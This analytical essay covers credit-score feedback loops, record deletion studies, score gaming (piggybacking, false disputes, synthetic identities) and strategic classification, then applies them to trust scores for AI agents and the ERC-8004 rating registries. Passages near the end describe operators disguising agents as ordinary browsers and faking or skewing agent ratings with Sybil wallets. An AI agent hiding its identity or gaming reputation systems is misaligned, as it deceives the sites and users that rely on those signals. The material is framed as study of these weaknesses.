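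It may not be obvious why an imprecise score should hurt anyone, since errors go in both directions. The reason is that a sensible lender discounts a good score if it is unreliable. Suppose applicants average 600 points, their true creditworthiness varies around that with a standard deviation of 50, and two of them score 700. The lender's best estimate is:

estimate = 600 + weight × (700 − 600), where weight = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

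For an applicant with a full file, the score's error has a standard deviation of 25. The weight on the score is 2,500/(2,500 + 625), or 0.8, and the estimate is 680. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the error for minority applicants was 2.2 times as large, which would mean a standard deviation of 55 here. The weight then falls to about 0.45 and the estimate to 645. With a cutoff of 660, the lender accepts the first applicant and refuses the second, although they have the same score.

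Most lenders want better-than-average risks, so imprecise scores mainly hurt good borrowers who can't prove that they are good. If the cutoff were below average, imprecision would help people with below-average scores. Blattner and Nelson calculated that equally precise scores would cut the gap in mortgage approvals by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom it already made economic sense to accept.

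People who can't borrow now build less credit history, which makes it harder for them to borrow later. Blattner and Nelson suggest the term "credit score hysteresis" for this persistence. A better algorithm won't fix it, because the credit file doesn't contain the information the algorithm would need.

### What happened when bad records disappeared

If bad records cause the hardship they predict, people should do better when the records disappear. Natural experiments in several countries have tested this, and their results differ.

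American credit bureaus must delete a bankruptcy from a person's file after ten years. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, followed about 44,000 people who had been through Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which cancels most debts in return for some of the person's property. He compared changes in the year the record disappeared with changes in other years. In that year, those with the best scores beforehand moved ahead of another 19% of the population, and their credit card limits rose by about $1,800. People with low scores, whose files contained other bad marks, saw little change.

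The improvement did not last, and within 18 months their scores were lower than the original ones would have predicted. They also owed more and were more likely to be behind on a payment. Musto concluded that the missing record had led lenders to give them too much credit, which is evidence that the old record had been preventing some defaults.

*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) had a better comparison group. In a Chapter 13 bankruptcy, people repay part of their debts over three to five years, and the bureaus delete the record after only seven years. The paper could therefore compare people whose records disappeared at seven years with Chapter 7 filers whose records remained. It used credit files for about 300,000 people and tax records for 3.5 million.

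Credit scores rose by 9 points, from an average of 594. Three years later, card limits were $1,328 higher, an increase of nearly half, and balances were $781 higher. Dobbie and colleagues found no sign of the later harm that Musto had reported. Employment barely changed, and the data rule out a gain of more than 0.4 percentage points after three years.

They attribute the difference to what the deleted record still predicted. Among people with similar credit scores, those with a recently deleted bankruptcy were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card within three years than those who had never filed, whose rate was 19.3%. For employers, the same record barely predicted whether someone would still be in the job three years later.

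A Swedish study found that bad credit records had a large effect on employment. Until October 2003, Swedish credit registries deleted missed payments at the end of the third calendar year. After that, they deleted each one exactly three years after recording it. Someone who defaulted in February 2000 therefore had a bad record almost eight months longer than someone who defaulted in February 2001. Almost nothing changed for people who defaulted in the last months of the year.

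Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, used these differences to study 15,232 pawnshop borrowers. Earlier deletion raised the share in full-year employment from 43% to about 46%. A full extra year with a bad record reduced wages by about $1,000, four times its effect on borrowing.

Employers seem to have caused most of this. In Sweden, they could see whether a person had missed any payments, but only lenders could see how many. After the records were deleted, credit increased only for people who had missed many payments, while employment increased about equally for people who had missed many or few. Access to credit therefore can't explain the increase in employment.

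Dobbie and colleagues suggest that the two countries differ because missed payments are much rarer in Sweden, so a bad record stands out more. In 2008, fewer than 1% of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage and a similar share were behind on another loan, whereas about 21% of American households were late on some debt. Another plausible explanation is that the Swedish records were about three years old, while the American bankruptcies were seven years old. The Swedish sample was also unusual because it consisted of pawnshop customers who had not missed another payment for 20 months.

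The Swedish result is the best evidence here that a bad record can cause hardship. A person who loses a job over a missed payment will probably find the next bill harder to pay, but this is an inference, because the study mainly covered jobs and wages.

### Who pays when records are deleted

All of these studies followed people whose own records disappeared. A law in Chile made it possible to test what happens to everyone else. In February 2012, it made credit bureaus stop reporting existing defaults for anyone whose defaults totaled less than about $5,000, which covered 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. According to press reports, the law was meant to help people who had fallen behind after the 2010 earthquake.

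Lenders could no longer tell many past defaulters from people who had always paid. If 100 past defaulters with a 20% risk of default look the same as 200 other people with a 5% risk, each of the 300 looks like a 10% risk, which helps the defaulters and hurts the others.

Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, measured both effects. They predicted each borrower's risk with and without the deleted records, then compared people whose predicted risk changed with those whose predicted risk stayed the same. After the deletion, borrowing rose by 11.8% among people who looked safer and fell by 6.4% among people who looked riskier. More people lost than gained, and total borrowing by the two groups fell by 3.5%. The median interest rate on small loans rose by about 5 percentage points, from 26%.

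The people who lost most had no defaults but otherwise looked much like the defaulters. They tended to be poorer and to have small loans. Three years later, the number of people with a reported default was almost back to its old level.

In 2017, the United States also removed court judgments and all other public records except bankruptcies from credit reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that people whose records were removed gained modestly, with their card limits rising by 6%. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from market segments where the records had been common.

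Chile's deletion was unusually broad because it covered recent defaults as well as old ones. Routine expiry removes only old records, which usually predict less. Most countries with credit bureaus have an expiry rule, but the period varies. Most bad records last three years in Sweden, six in Britain and Canada, and fifteen in Brazil. A short period helps people recover from a job loss or an illness, but it somewhat disadvantages borrowers who have no past defaults and no other way to show it.

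### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders can also try to fill the gap in their data with reject inference, in which the developer estimates how refused applicants would have behaved and adds those estimates to the training data. The method costs lenders little, but it usually relies on a model of accepted borrowers, so it can repeat the mistakes it is meant to correct.

Real outcomes are the best check on how rejected applicants would have repaid. The German online lender Kreditech granted 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that the default rate on these loans was 1.7 times the rate among applicants accepted through scoring. Kreditech had accepted 69% of its other applicants and rejected 31%. If the unscored borrowers were typical of those applicants, the rejected ones would have defaulted about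 3.2 times as often as the accepted ones (0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 3.2 ≈ 1.7).

The scores were therefore useful, but they also excluded many people who would have repaid. For example, if 10% of accepted borrowers defaulted, about 32% of rejected applicants would have defaulted, so 68% would have repaid.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious guess. The lender sets a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying and trains the model against the worst case in that range. They prove that each retrained model stays within a known distance of the one the lender would get with complete data. In their lending experiment, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. The guarantee depends on the ranges, though. If the lender knows nothing about a group, the range runs from 0 to 100% and the guarantee is weak.

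### Letting some blocked payments through

Stripe's answer was to collect the missing outcomes. In the simplest version that Manapat describes, the company picks 5% of the payments it would have blocked, at random, and lets them through. Each of these payments stands for 20 similar ones. His example has a million payments:

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50, let through | Estimate for all above 50 |
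|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 890,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 900,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |

The filter catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. From the sample of released payments, the company also estimates that about 20,000 of the payments the filter flags are legitimate, and so would be false declines. When developers train the next model, they count each released payment 20 times so that the data resemble what the company would see without the filter.

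Releasing these payments lets through 4,000 frauds that the filter would have stopped. To reduce that number, Stripe releases more payments near the cutoff, where the model is least certain, and very few with scores near 100. A risk team could set a monthly budget for these losses, say $10,000. Each released payment then gets a weight of one divided by its chance of release.

If the company releases only one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, this method counts each released payment 10,000 times. Stripe's estimates therefore jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the data. The method also requires independent events, but a thief may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat recommends releasing or blocking all the attempts in a session together.

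### A thousand new agents

New agents have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 of them arrive at a website. The score issuer knows nothing about them and gives each a neutral trust score of 0.5, much as the proposed AGTP standard starts newcomers in a neutral band. The site admits only agents with scores of 0.6 or above, so it turns them all away. None builds a record, so a month later they all still have 0.5, even if they are all well behaved.

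Suppose a site scores agents with the formula (good visits + 1)/(all visits + 2). A new agent scores 1/2, which is below the site's cutoff, so the site blocks it. One good visit would raise its score to 2/3, enough for the site to let it in from then on, but the cutoff prevents that first visit.

If the site admits 50 of the 1,000 at random and 45 behave well, the estimate for the whole group is 90%. Its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/50), or about 4.2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 79% to 96%. Even the low end is far above the 0.5 that the issuer assumed.

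That 90% describes the group, not any one agent. If the site admits the other 950, it should expect about 95 of them to misbehave, and the trial doesn't show which ones.

The calculation also assumes 50 independent agents. If they were ten copies each of five products, the site might have learned little more than it would from five visits, and the standard error would be about 13 points. One party could also control many of the agents as Sybil identities and have them all behave well during the trial. Randomizing by operator would be safer if the site can identify the operators.

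### When one bad session is expensive

Whether random admission is worthwhile depends on what a bad session costs. If a good session earns the site $2 and a bad one costs $5 in wasted capacity, the 50 admissions earn $65 overall (45 × $2 − 5 × $5). If each bad session costs $500 because the agent places fake orders, the trial loses $2,410. The trial breaks even when each bad session costs $18.

Rare disasters are a bigger problem. Suppose one session in 1,000 ends with an agent emptying a customer's account. A trial of 50 sessions would miss this about 95% of the time, since 0.999^50 is about 0.95. The site would need about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and by then a customer would have lost their money. A payment company can set a budget for fraud because the loss on each card is limited, but a hospital or a bank could hardly justify admitting unknown agents with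 full powers at random.

Such a site could limit what newcomers may do, for example by letting them read prices and fill a basket but requiring the user to approve the payment. It could then relax the limits for agents that behave well. This caps the damage but also limits the evidence, because an agent that has read 500 pages without trouble has not shown that it can handle money.

If many sites buy scores from the same issuer, a site that admits newcomers takes the risk while all the others benefit from the results, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first. A borrower refused by one bank may still build a credit file with a loan from another, but an agent can't do the same if every site uses the same score and cutoff. An issuer could share the risk by paying sites for trial admissions or by running the trials itself.

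### Which loops matter for agents

Thin files could be a serious problem for agents, because some signals that issuers use, such as purchases and market adoption in HUMAN Security's ratings, depend on sites admitting the agent. An agent can't buy anything on a site that blocks it, and it won't be widely adopted if many sites block it. A small developer's honest agent could therefore stay at a low trust level while a large company's assistant, which sites can't easily refuse, builds a record within days.

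It makes sense for bad marks on borrowers' credit files to expire after some years, because their circumstances usually improve gradually after an illness or a job loss. An operator can fix an agent overnight or leave the same fault in place for years, so an agent's bad marks would be better removed after a confirmed repair than after a fixed period. Chile's experience is a reason not to wipe all agents' records at once, since newcomers with no misconduct would then look as risky as agents that had caused trouble.

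The usual self-fulfilling mechanism is weaker for agents. An agent that a site blocks does not lose a job or fall ill, and it runs just as well the next day. Its users may, for example, miss a medical appointment or pay more for a ticket, but their hardship does not make the agent behave worse. The harm therefore doesn't show up in the agent's score, and an issuer that looked only at its own data would not notice it.

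An agent's score can still affect its behavior in other ways. Some agents retry many times when blocked, and a site may treat the repeated requests as abuse. An operator that loses customers because its agent identifies itself honestly may disguise the agent as an ordinary browser. If the site detects the disguise, the agent's score falls further, and the low score is now accurate.

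## How borrowers and lenders gamed credit scores

Applicant B, who scored 110 on the 1977 scorecard against a cutoff of 150, could have gained points in several ways. Repaying the finance company loan would have added 22 points and left B with less debt and a better chance of repaying the next loan. Opening a checking and a savings account with a few dollars in each would have added 24 points but barely changed B's finances. Applying under the name of someone with a clean credit bureau record would have added 56 points, enough on its own to pass.

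Paying off a loan makes a borrower a better credit risk, so lenders have good reason to encourage it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) makes the same point about exams, which may lead students to study. Opening two nearly empty accounts raises the score without making the borrower a better risk, and borrowing someone else's name fakes the identity behind the score.

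A lender often can't tell real improvement from gaming. One borrower pays off a credit card for good, while another pays it off a week before applying for a mortgage and runs the balance up again afterwards. On the day of the application, their credit files look the same. Operators of software agents can game trust scores too, by collecting fake ratings or resetting an agent's identity, but credit has a much longer record of such tricks and of attempts to stop them.

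### Renting a stranger's credit history

An authorized user may spend on someone else's credit card but does not owe the bill. Since 1975, rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act have required lenders to report the account for an authorized user who is the cardholder's spouse, and to consider it when that spouse applies for credit. Before then, banks often reported a couple's accounts only in the husband's name, which left many wives without a credit record.

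Banks generally reported all authorized users, without noting which were spouses. The account's whole history then appeared in the user's file, including the years before the user joined. A cardholder could therefore help a child's credit, or a stranger's, by adding them to the account.

According to *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), companies began in 2007 to sell an arrangement that became known as piggybacking. The customer paid a fee, and the company gave part of it to a cardholder with a good record, who added the customer to the account. The customer received neither a card nor the account number, and so couldn't charge anything to the account.

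American Banker's *crackdown on piggybacking creates unintentional woes* reports that lenders complained to Fair Isaac. In June 2007, the firm announced that its next score, FICO 08, would ignore authorized users. Fair Isaac's chief executive, Mark Greene, promised to help end practices that misrepresented credit histories for profit, according to *A Change in the FICO Scoring System Seals the Gap* (2007).

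The change would have affected many people who had done nothing wrong. About 35% of credit files included an authorized user account, according to American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08*. American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update* reports that several banks told Fair Isaac they relied on its score to meet their legal duty to consider a spouse's credit.

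Fair Isaac backed down in 2008. In *Fair Isaac Innovation Will Restore Authorized User Accounts*, the company said it had found a way to count authorized users' accounts again while greatly reducing the effect of tampering, but it did not say how. Microblink's *Credit Piggybacking*, a vendor's glossary entry, says many scoring models now give such accounts less weight, particularly if the cardholder and the authorized user share neither an address nor a surname. A test like that would catch most strangers, but also a student who lives away from a parent with a different surname.

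A former Fair Isaac manager blamed the card issuers for not asking how each authorized user was related to the cardholder. Some people would have lied, but honest answers would have let Fair Isaac score a wife differently from a stranger who had paid to be added to the account. Without those answers, it had to guess the relationship from the rest of the credit file.

### How far a rented account could move a score

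To estimate what a customer could gain, Avery and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, added one imaginary account to each of 232,467 people's credit records. The account was 16 years old, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. They then recalculated everyone's score with a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to resemble commercial ones. Unlike FICO scores, its scores run from 0 to 100 and show a person's rank in the population, so a score of 45 is higher than about 45% of people's scores.

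The average gain was 6.9 points, but it varied a lot with what was already in the file:

| Existing file | Average score before | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer accounts | 44.6 | 19.4 |
| Oldest account less than two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 |
| More than ten accounts | 53.7 | 3.5 |

With a rented account, more than a quarter of the subprime borrowers, the riskiest group, moved up to near-prime or better, including about half of those with thin credit files. Renting an account did little to hide a recent bad record, and only 7.9% of the subprime borrowers who had fallen behind at least twice in the past two years reached near-prime.

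The people most likely to pay for credit repair were among those it helped least. FICO gave evidence for the Federal Trade Commission against a credit repair firm that had promised scores in the 700s. FICO's simulations showed that adding clean accounts to a low-scoring file rarely raised the score that high in a short time.

These estimates are close to an upper limit, because the imaginary account was better than most real ones. They also don't measure how common piggybacking was, because no one could tell paying strangers from relatives in the bureaus' files.

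Avery and colleagues also rebuilt their model without any authorized user accounts. It predicted new defaults almost as well, with one standard measure of accuracy falling from 57.1 to 57.0. Authorized users lost only 0.3 points on average, but those with thin files lost about 5. The accounts also improved the model's accuracy more for people with thin or short files than for most others. Ignoring the accounts would have stopped piggybacking with little loss of accuracy for lenders, but it would have hurt mainly newcomers, who had the least other credit history.

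### Disputing records that are accurate

The right to dispute errors in a credit file also lets people challenge accurate records. A bureau must delete any disputed item it can't verify, normally within 30 days, so a credit repair firm can dispute every bad mark in a customer's file and hope that some lenders don't answer in time. The bureau may restore an item if the lender later confirms it, but by then the customer may already have a mortgage.

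A false claim of identity theft works faster. Since a 2003 amendment to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, bureaus have had to block items that a person attributes to identity theft within four business days. The person must prove their identity, supply an official theft report and state that the transactions were not theirs. The bureau can lift the block if it finds the person misrepresented the facts, and lying in the report can be a crime.

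Identity theft victims need credit bureaus to act on their claims quickly, because a thief's unpaid debts can make them lose out on a home or a job. But quick action is just as helpful to people who falsely claim identity theft to hide their own missed payments. If bureaus demanded more proof, they would stop some false claims but also leave some victims with a thief's debts on their credit reports.

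Congress had already regulated credit repair firms through the Credit Repair Organizations Act of 1996, which bans them from charging before they have done the promised work. They may not make misleading statements to bureaus or lenders about a customer's credit, advise customers to do so, or help customers use a new identity to hide a bad record. Firms must give customers a written contract, three business days to cancel it, and a notice that they can dispute errors themselves.

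The ban on advance payment makes empty promises much less profitable. The act still lets firms send disputes for their customers, since some people need help with a real error. It can't stop people from sending false disputes on their own.

### Borrowers who do not exist

A synthetic identity is an invented person with a credit file. It usually combines a real Social Security number, often a child's, with a made-up name and date of birth. The fraud typically goes through four stages:

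1. The invented person applies for credit. The lender refuses because the bureau has no file, but the application itself can cause the bureau to open one.
2. After more applications, a lender grants a small account.
3. The fraudster pays the bills on time for months or years, and lenders raise the limits. Piggybacking can shorten this stage, as Microblink notes, because the new file takes on an old account's history.
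4. The fraudster borrows as much as possible on every account at about the same time and disappears.

Until the last stage, the score accurately reflects the fraudster's payments, which did arrive on time. But the fraudster treats those payments as an investment. If two years of interest and fees cost $1,000 and the final round of borrowing brings in $20,000, the fraudster comes out $19,000 ahead. A higher cutoff would only make the fraudster wait longer before the final round.

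These frauds are also hard to count. A child may not discover the misuse until years later, and a lender that believes the borrower was real records an ordinary default. A scoring model trained on those defaults gives lower scores to short, spotless files, which hurts young people and immigrants who have just begun to borrow.

Checking an applicant's identity works better than refining the score. Since 2020, the Social Security Administration has let approved lenders check electronically, with the customer's consent, whether a name, Social Security number and date of birth match its records. This catches invented names, but not thieves who use all of a real person's details.

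### The 620 cutoff

Lenders can game a score too. Many mortgage lenders sell their loans to investors, who never meet the borrower and judge each loan by a few recorded facts, such as the credit score. A lender could also find out whether the borrower's job is secure, but it has little reason to do that work when the investors won't see the result.

In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cautioned against lending to people with FICO scores below 620. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, argue that private investors kept using 620 as a rule of thumb, so a loan to someone with a score of 621 was easier to sell than a loan to someone with 619. These two borrowers are almost equally risky, so any large difference in how their loans perform probably comes from how the lender treated them.

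The study covered more than a million home loans made from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little proof of income, investors held more than twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 should have been slightly safer, but their default rate was higher by roughly 0.5 to 1.25 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 5%. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked these borrowers less carefully because they expected to sell the loans.

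Loans with full proof of income support this explanation, because their paperwork already covers the borrower's finances and a lender who screens less carefully misses less. Investors seemed to use a cutoff score of 600 for these loans. Twice as many sold loans scored just above the cutoff as just below it, but the default rates of the two groups did not differ significantly.

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, explain the jump at 620 differently. Keys and colleagues had mainly used data on loans that lenders had sold, so they could not show that the share sold rose at 620. Bubb and Kaufman added loans that lenders had kept and found that the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share sold did not. They argue that lenders examined applicants below 620 more closely because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told them to. In their account, the jump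 shows that large buyers could control how lenders worked.

Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans for private investors, which were separate markets. Bubb and Kaufman answered that at least 18% of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found the jump in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) then used data that included loans banks had kept, and still found that selling loans affected how lenders screened subprime borrowers with little proof of income.

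Bubb and Kaufman make the stronger case about the cutoff itself, because loan sales can't easily explain a jump in defaults where sales didn't jump. Selling loans may still have affected how careful lenders were elsewhere. Both sides agree that lenders looked less closely at borrowers just above 620. A small difference in score therefore led to a large difference in checking, and borrowers just above the cutoff defaulted more often than those just below it.

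### When lenders stop looking beyond the score

A score can also lose accuracy across its whole range. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score. A lender interviews them and refuses ten whose jobs look insecure. Of the other 90, 5% default, so a model built from the lender's files predicts a 5% default rate for anyone with that score. The lender then starts selling its loans and stops asking about jobs, so it approves all 100 applicants. If the ten it would have refused default at a rate of 40%, the 100 loans produce 8.5 defaults on average (4.5 from the 90 and 4 from the ten), while the model still predicts five.

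The economists Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig fitted a default model to subprime mortgages from a period when lenders sold fewer of their loans, then applied it to mortgages from the years when sales were common. The model predicted too few defaults, particularly among borrowers for whom unrecorded facts mattered most. Falling house prices also pushed up defaults in those years, so lenders' behavior is probably only part of the explanation.

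No borrower in the example has cheated, and every recorded fact is true. The old score worked partly because loan officers did something that the file did not record. Retesting the model on the old loans would not reveal the problem.

### Strategic classification

Lenders usually respond to gaming by keeping the formula secret, dropping factors that are easy to fake, or retraining the model. Another approach is to design the rule on the assumption that people will respond to it. Computer scientists call this strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and three colleagues. The lender announces a rule, people change their behavior if the reward is worth the effort or expense, and the lender applies the rule to the behavior it observes.

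Suppose a loan is worth $100 to each applicant, and applicants can buy credit score points for $5 each without becoming any safer. If the cutoff is 600, everyone with a true score of 580 or more can reach it without spending more than the loan is worth. A lender that wants only people with true scores of at least 600 should therefore announce a cutoff of 620.

This admits the right people but wastes their money. Someone with a true score of 605, who used to pass for free, now has to spend $75 on 15 points that give the lender no information.

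The rule also fails if gaming costs some people more than others. Suppose a second applicant with a true score of 605 has to pay $20 per point. Reaching 620 would cost $300, so this applicant gives up and the lender refuses the loan. An applicant with a true score of 602 who can buy points for $5 each spends $90 and passes.

### The experiment in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested a rule of this kind on real people. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that score them on how they use their phones. The researchers built a similar app and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid people according to its prediction of a personal characteristic, such as income or intelligence.

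In the first weeks, the app recorded how people normally used their phones. It then offered small rewards for single actions, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The responses showed how hard each behavior was to change. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages easier than incoming ones.

The researchers assumed that each further change costs a person more than the last. People then stop where the next change would cost as much as it earns:

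change in behavior = reward per action / cost factor

The standard rule for guessing income subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. The estimated cost factors were 0.035 for texts and 0.48 for calls. A typical person who knew the rule should therefore send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395/0.035) but make only about one more call (0.625/0.48).

If everybody cut exactly 11 texts, the app could correct for it. But people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behavior as those at the 10th, so a low text count could come from either a high earner or someone skilled at gaming the app.

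The new rule accounted for this. It reduced the penalty per text to 0.107 cents, which should lead people to cut only about three texts, and left the reward for calls almost unchanged at 0.542 cents. Dropping texts from the rule would have lost any information they still gave about income.

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if their phone use resembled that of a certain type of person, such as a high earner. Some participants learned only which type would earn the payment. Others also saw the formula and a calculator for trying out different behavior. In an example message from the online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), the payment starts at 200 shillings, falls by 1 for every 10 texts sent and rises by 5 for every 10 calls made.

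The table shows the typical error in the payments across all the characteristics tested, measured as the root mean squared error, which gives large mistakes extra weight:

| | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rule designed for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. The new rule, when disclosed, had an error only 9.3% higher than the standard rule had when kept secret, so it avoided about 59% of the increase caused by disclosing the standard rule.

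The 9.3% figure has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 18%. The figure also includes a small advantage that the new rule had even when it was secret. The new rule's error was about 11% higher when it was disclosed than when it was secret. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was too small to distinguish from chance.

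On the data from the first weeks, when people had no reason to change their behavior, the new rule's error was about 2% higher than the standard rule's. A lender whose customers never respond to the formula would do slightly better with the standard rule.

### How far the Kenyan result carries over

The experiment measured only gaming, since making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income. Gaming can still make the app's guesses more accurate if the people it is meant to identify also find gaming easiest. Disclosure made the guesses worse on average, but the new rule's error for income was slightly lower when the formula was disclosed ($3.48) than when it was secret ($3.53), a difference that could easily be chance. A credit score that rewards paying on time could benefit from disclosure if more people then paid on time. The Kenyan figures can't show how large that benefit would be.

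Phone use also predicted income and intelligence only weakly, and the stakes were low. Someone who wants a $20,000 loan will try harder to game a score than someone who hopes to win $10. A lender would have to measure how hard it is for its own applicants to game its score, and this is easier to measure for text messages than for something like a false identity-theft claim.

Guesses about those costs may be better than nothing. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations where people knew the formula, a rule built on these guesses predicted income much better than the standard rule did, and predicted intelligence about as well.

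Retraining, the usual alternative, can fail badly. In one simulation, the standard rule relied heavily on a behavior that was easy to fake. People faked it, so the retrained rule gave it almost no weight. They then stopped faking it, the behavior looked informative, and the next version relied on it again. The rule was still alternating after 1,000 rounds. The researchers chose numbers that made gaming unusually harmful, but the example shows why a model that looks accurate in every test can still fail whenever its developers use it.

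Secrecy worked in Kenya for the short time it lasted. When participants did not know the formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behavior went in the direction that the app rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they knew it. But each person had little chance to experiment. Björkegren and colleagues also cite a news report about a fraudster who spent several months testing a phone lender with 30 SIM cards, worked out how it approved loans, and took $30,000 in one day. When a formula leaks in this way, the lender loses some of the accuracy that secrecy was meant to protect, while its honest customers still don't know how it scores them.

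## Agent reputation on Ethereum's ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is an open standard for rating AI agents. It has no secret formula to work out, and an operator can create as many identities as it likes for almost nothing. By comparison, the fraudster who worked out a phone lender's secret formula needed 30 SIM cards. The ratings are stored on Ethereum and other public blockchains, so researchers can study how people use them and how easily an operator could fake them.

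A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, so no single company can delete an entry. People and programs add entries from wallets, which are accounts controlled by a secret key. Anyone can open a wallet without giving a name. Each entry requires a small fee.

### Three registries and no formula

The standard describes three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file. The file describes the agent and lists its service endpoints, the addresses where customers can reach it.
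- The reputation registry stores ratings.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by a company that runs the same job again. By mid-May 2026 it was not yet in operation on the main blockchains.

Each agent registered under ERC-8004 has an ID number tied to a token, and the token's owner can sell it. Ratings stay with the number, so the buyer also gets the agent's record. In credit piggybacking, people similarly paid to be added to a stranger's credit card account so that its history would appear on their own credit reports.

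The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent accepting a job to authorize the customer to rate it. A later version from Ethereum kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. In the *ERC-8004* thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one contributor asked to drop the authorization because it discouraged feedback without stopping Sybil identities. That seems right, since an operator could authorize its own fake customers and an agent that planned to cheat could refuse to authorize real ones.

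According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), any wallet may rate an agent except the owner's wallet and any wallet the owner has approved to manage the agent. The reviewer doesn't need a deposit, an old wallet or proof of having used the agent. An operator can therefore rate its own agent from a new wallet.

A rating is a number, usually with a tag such as "quality" or "speed" and sometimes with a link to evidence. To read a score, a relying party chooses which reviewers' wallets and which tag to count, and the registry returns the average. Suppose wallets A, B and C each gave an agent 100 and wallet D gave it 20. A shop that counts all four gets a score of 80, while one that counts only A and D gets 60.

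The standard sets no scoring formula because its users need different things. Its text mentions both ordering pizza and medical diagnosis. Other companies are expected to build scores from the public ratings. Quicknode's search site for agents, for example, counts only ratings between 0 and 100 under certain tags, and it gives less weight to wallets with little history. The weighting makes fake reviewers harder to set up, but it also discounts ratings from honest customers with new wallets. The site lowers an agent's reliability score if reviewers withdraw many ratings, so a rival might be able to hurt an agent by posting good ratings and then withdrawing them.

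### What the registries contained

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers registrations and ratings on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch in early 2026 to May 13. The data includes 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
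| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of the agents had no link to a file, and on Base, 37% had none. BNB Smart Chain had many valid files, but few declared a service, and about half of its registrations used the same template description of a trading agent. The share of working agents is probably lower than even the 3 to 15%, because a declared endpoint may not work.

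A placeholder registration is not necessarily deceptive. The platform Nookplot, for example, registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to different wallets. But the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are in use. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based AI markets had more than 550,000 registered identities by October.

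### Cheap ratings on different scales

The number in a rating has no fixed meaning. Some reviewers entered a score out of 5, others a score out of 100, and others an agent's revenue in dollars. Comparing only ratings with the same tag doesn't solve the problem, since on Ethereum the tag "review" included both scores out of 5 and scores out of 100. Scores also barely agreed between blockchains, with a correlation of only 0.05 for the 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. By contrast, a given FICO score stood for the same risk at every credit bureau.

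The registry's plain average also lets one reviewer decide the result. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating moves the average to any target when its value is:

new rating = (n + 1) × target − n × m

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. The registry would accept a single rating of about −155,000, which would bring that average down to 0.

Ignoring ratings outside 0 to 100, as Quicknode does, stops this attack. Pushing the same agent below 90 would then take 171 ratings of zero, which would cost 46 cents at the median price on Base. One wallet could send them all unless the relying party limits repeat ratings. A single top rating is enough to lift the typical rated agent's average past 90.

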